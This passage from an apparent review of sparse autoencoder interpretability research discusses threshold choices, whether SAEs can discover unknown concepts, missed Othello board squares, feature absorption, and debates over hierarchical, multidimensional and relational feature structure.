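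The interventions show that these latents have the effect their tokens suggest. The figure of a quarter is less informative because it depends on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set the threshold for each of three criteria so that half the latents in one chosen layer would meet it. In that layer, 12.5 per cent of latents would therefore meet all three if the criteria were independent, and 50 per cent if they always agreed. A latent for words about cold also doesn't specify what is cold, as a world state must.

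*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are useful when you don't know what to look for, because they produce candidate concepts without labels. If you already know the concept, you can label examples and train a probe. This is a reasonable defence against the negative results, which all concern known concepts. It also fits the study of world states, since a researcher who doesn't know a model's units can't train probes for them. But an SAE can be useful for discovery and still miss too much to show whether a model represents a particular concept. Huben's SAE missed most of the squares in Othello-GPT, and nobody could have told that from its readable latents without knowing the board.

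### Does language need more than separate features?

The case for separate features is that they have worked well enough to be worth improving. McDougall and colleagues write that a growing body of work suggests sparse sums of dictionary directions approximate many activations well. Bussmann and colleagues argue that absorption and similar faults come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental. Their results support this for absorption on Gemma-2-2B, where changing the loss removed most of it. The chess results give no such support for combinations, and their explanation that the chess model is too small remains untested.

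Others think that the list needs structure, though they disagree about what kind. Tue Cao and colleagues argue for a hierarchy, and Luo and colleagues for features with their own timescales. Engels and colleagues showed that some features have several dimensions that cannot be separated. Wattenberg and Viégas focus on relations, as do Lee and colleagues for the Othello board, and neither a hierarchy nor separate timescales provide these. The positions are compatible, since a model could use all of these structures at once. Adding only one may therefore improve some scores without addressing other parts of the problem.

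Grindrod goes further and doubts that large dictionaries reveal basic features at all. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that is consistent with this doubt. When a dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented something new, and the rest represented much the same concepts more sparsely. If growing dictionaries were approaching a fixed list of basic features, one would expect the existing latents to stay the same and the new ones to represent the missing features. Liu and Deng question the assumption that every latent has a meaning that can be put into words. Some latents may instead serve the model's internal computation, for example by directing attention from one token to another.

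McDougall and colleagues' list of open problems for users of Gemma Scope 2 includes whether SAEs learn false combinations of independent features to improve sparsity, as they do in toy models, and whether anyone can fix this. It also includes searching for truly nonlinear features, which a sum of directions could not represent no matter how large the dictionary.
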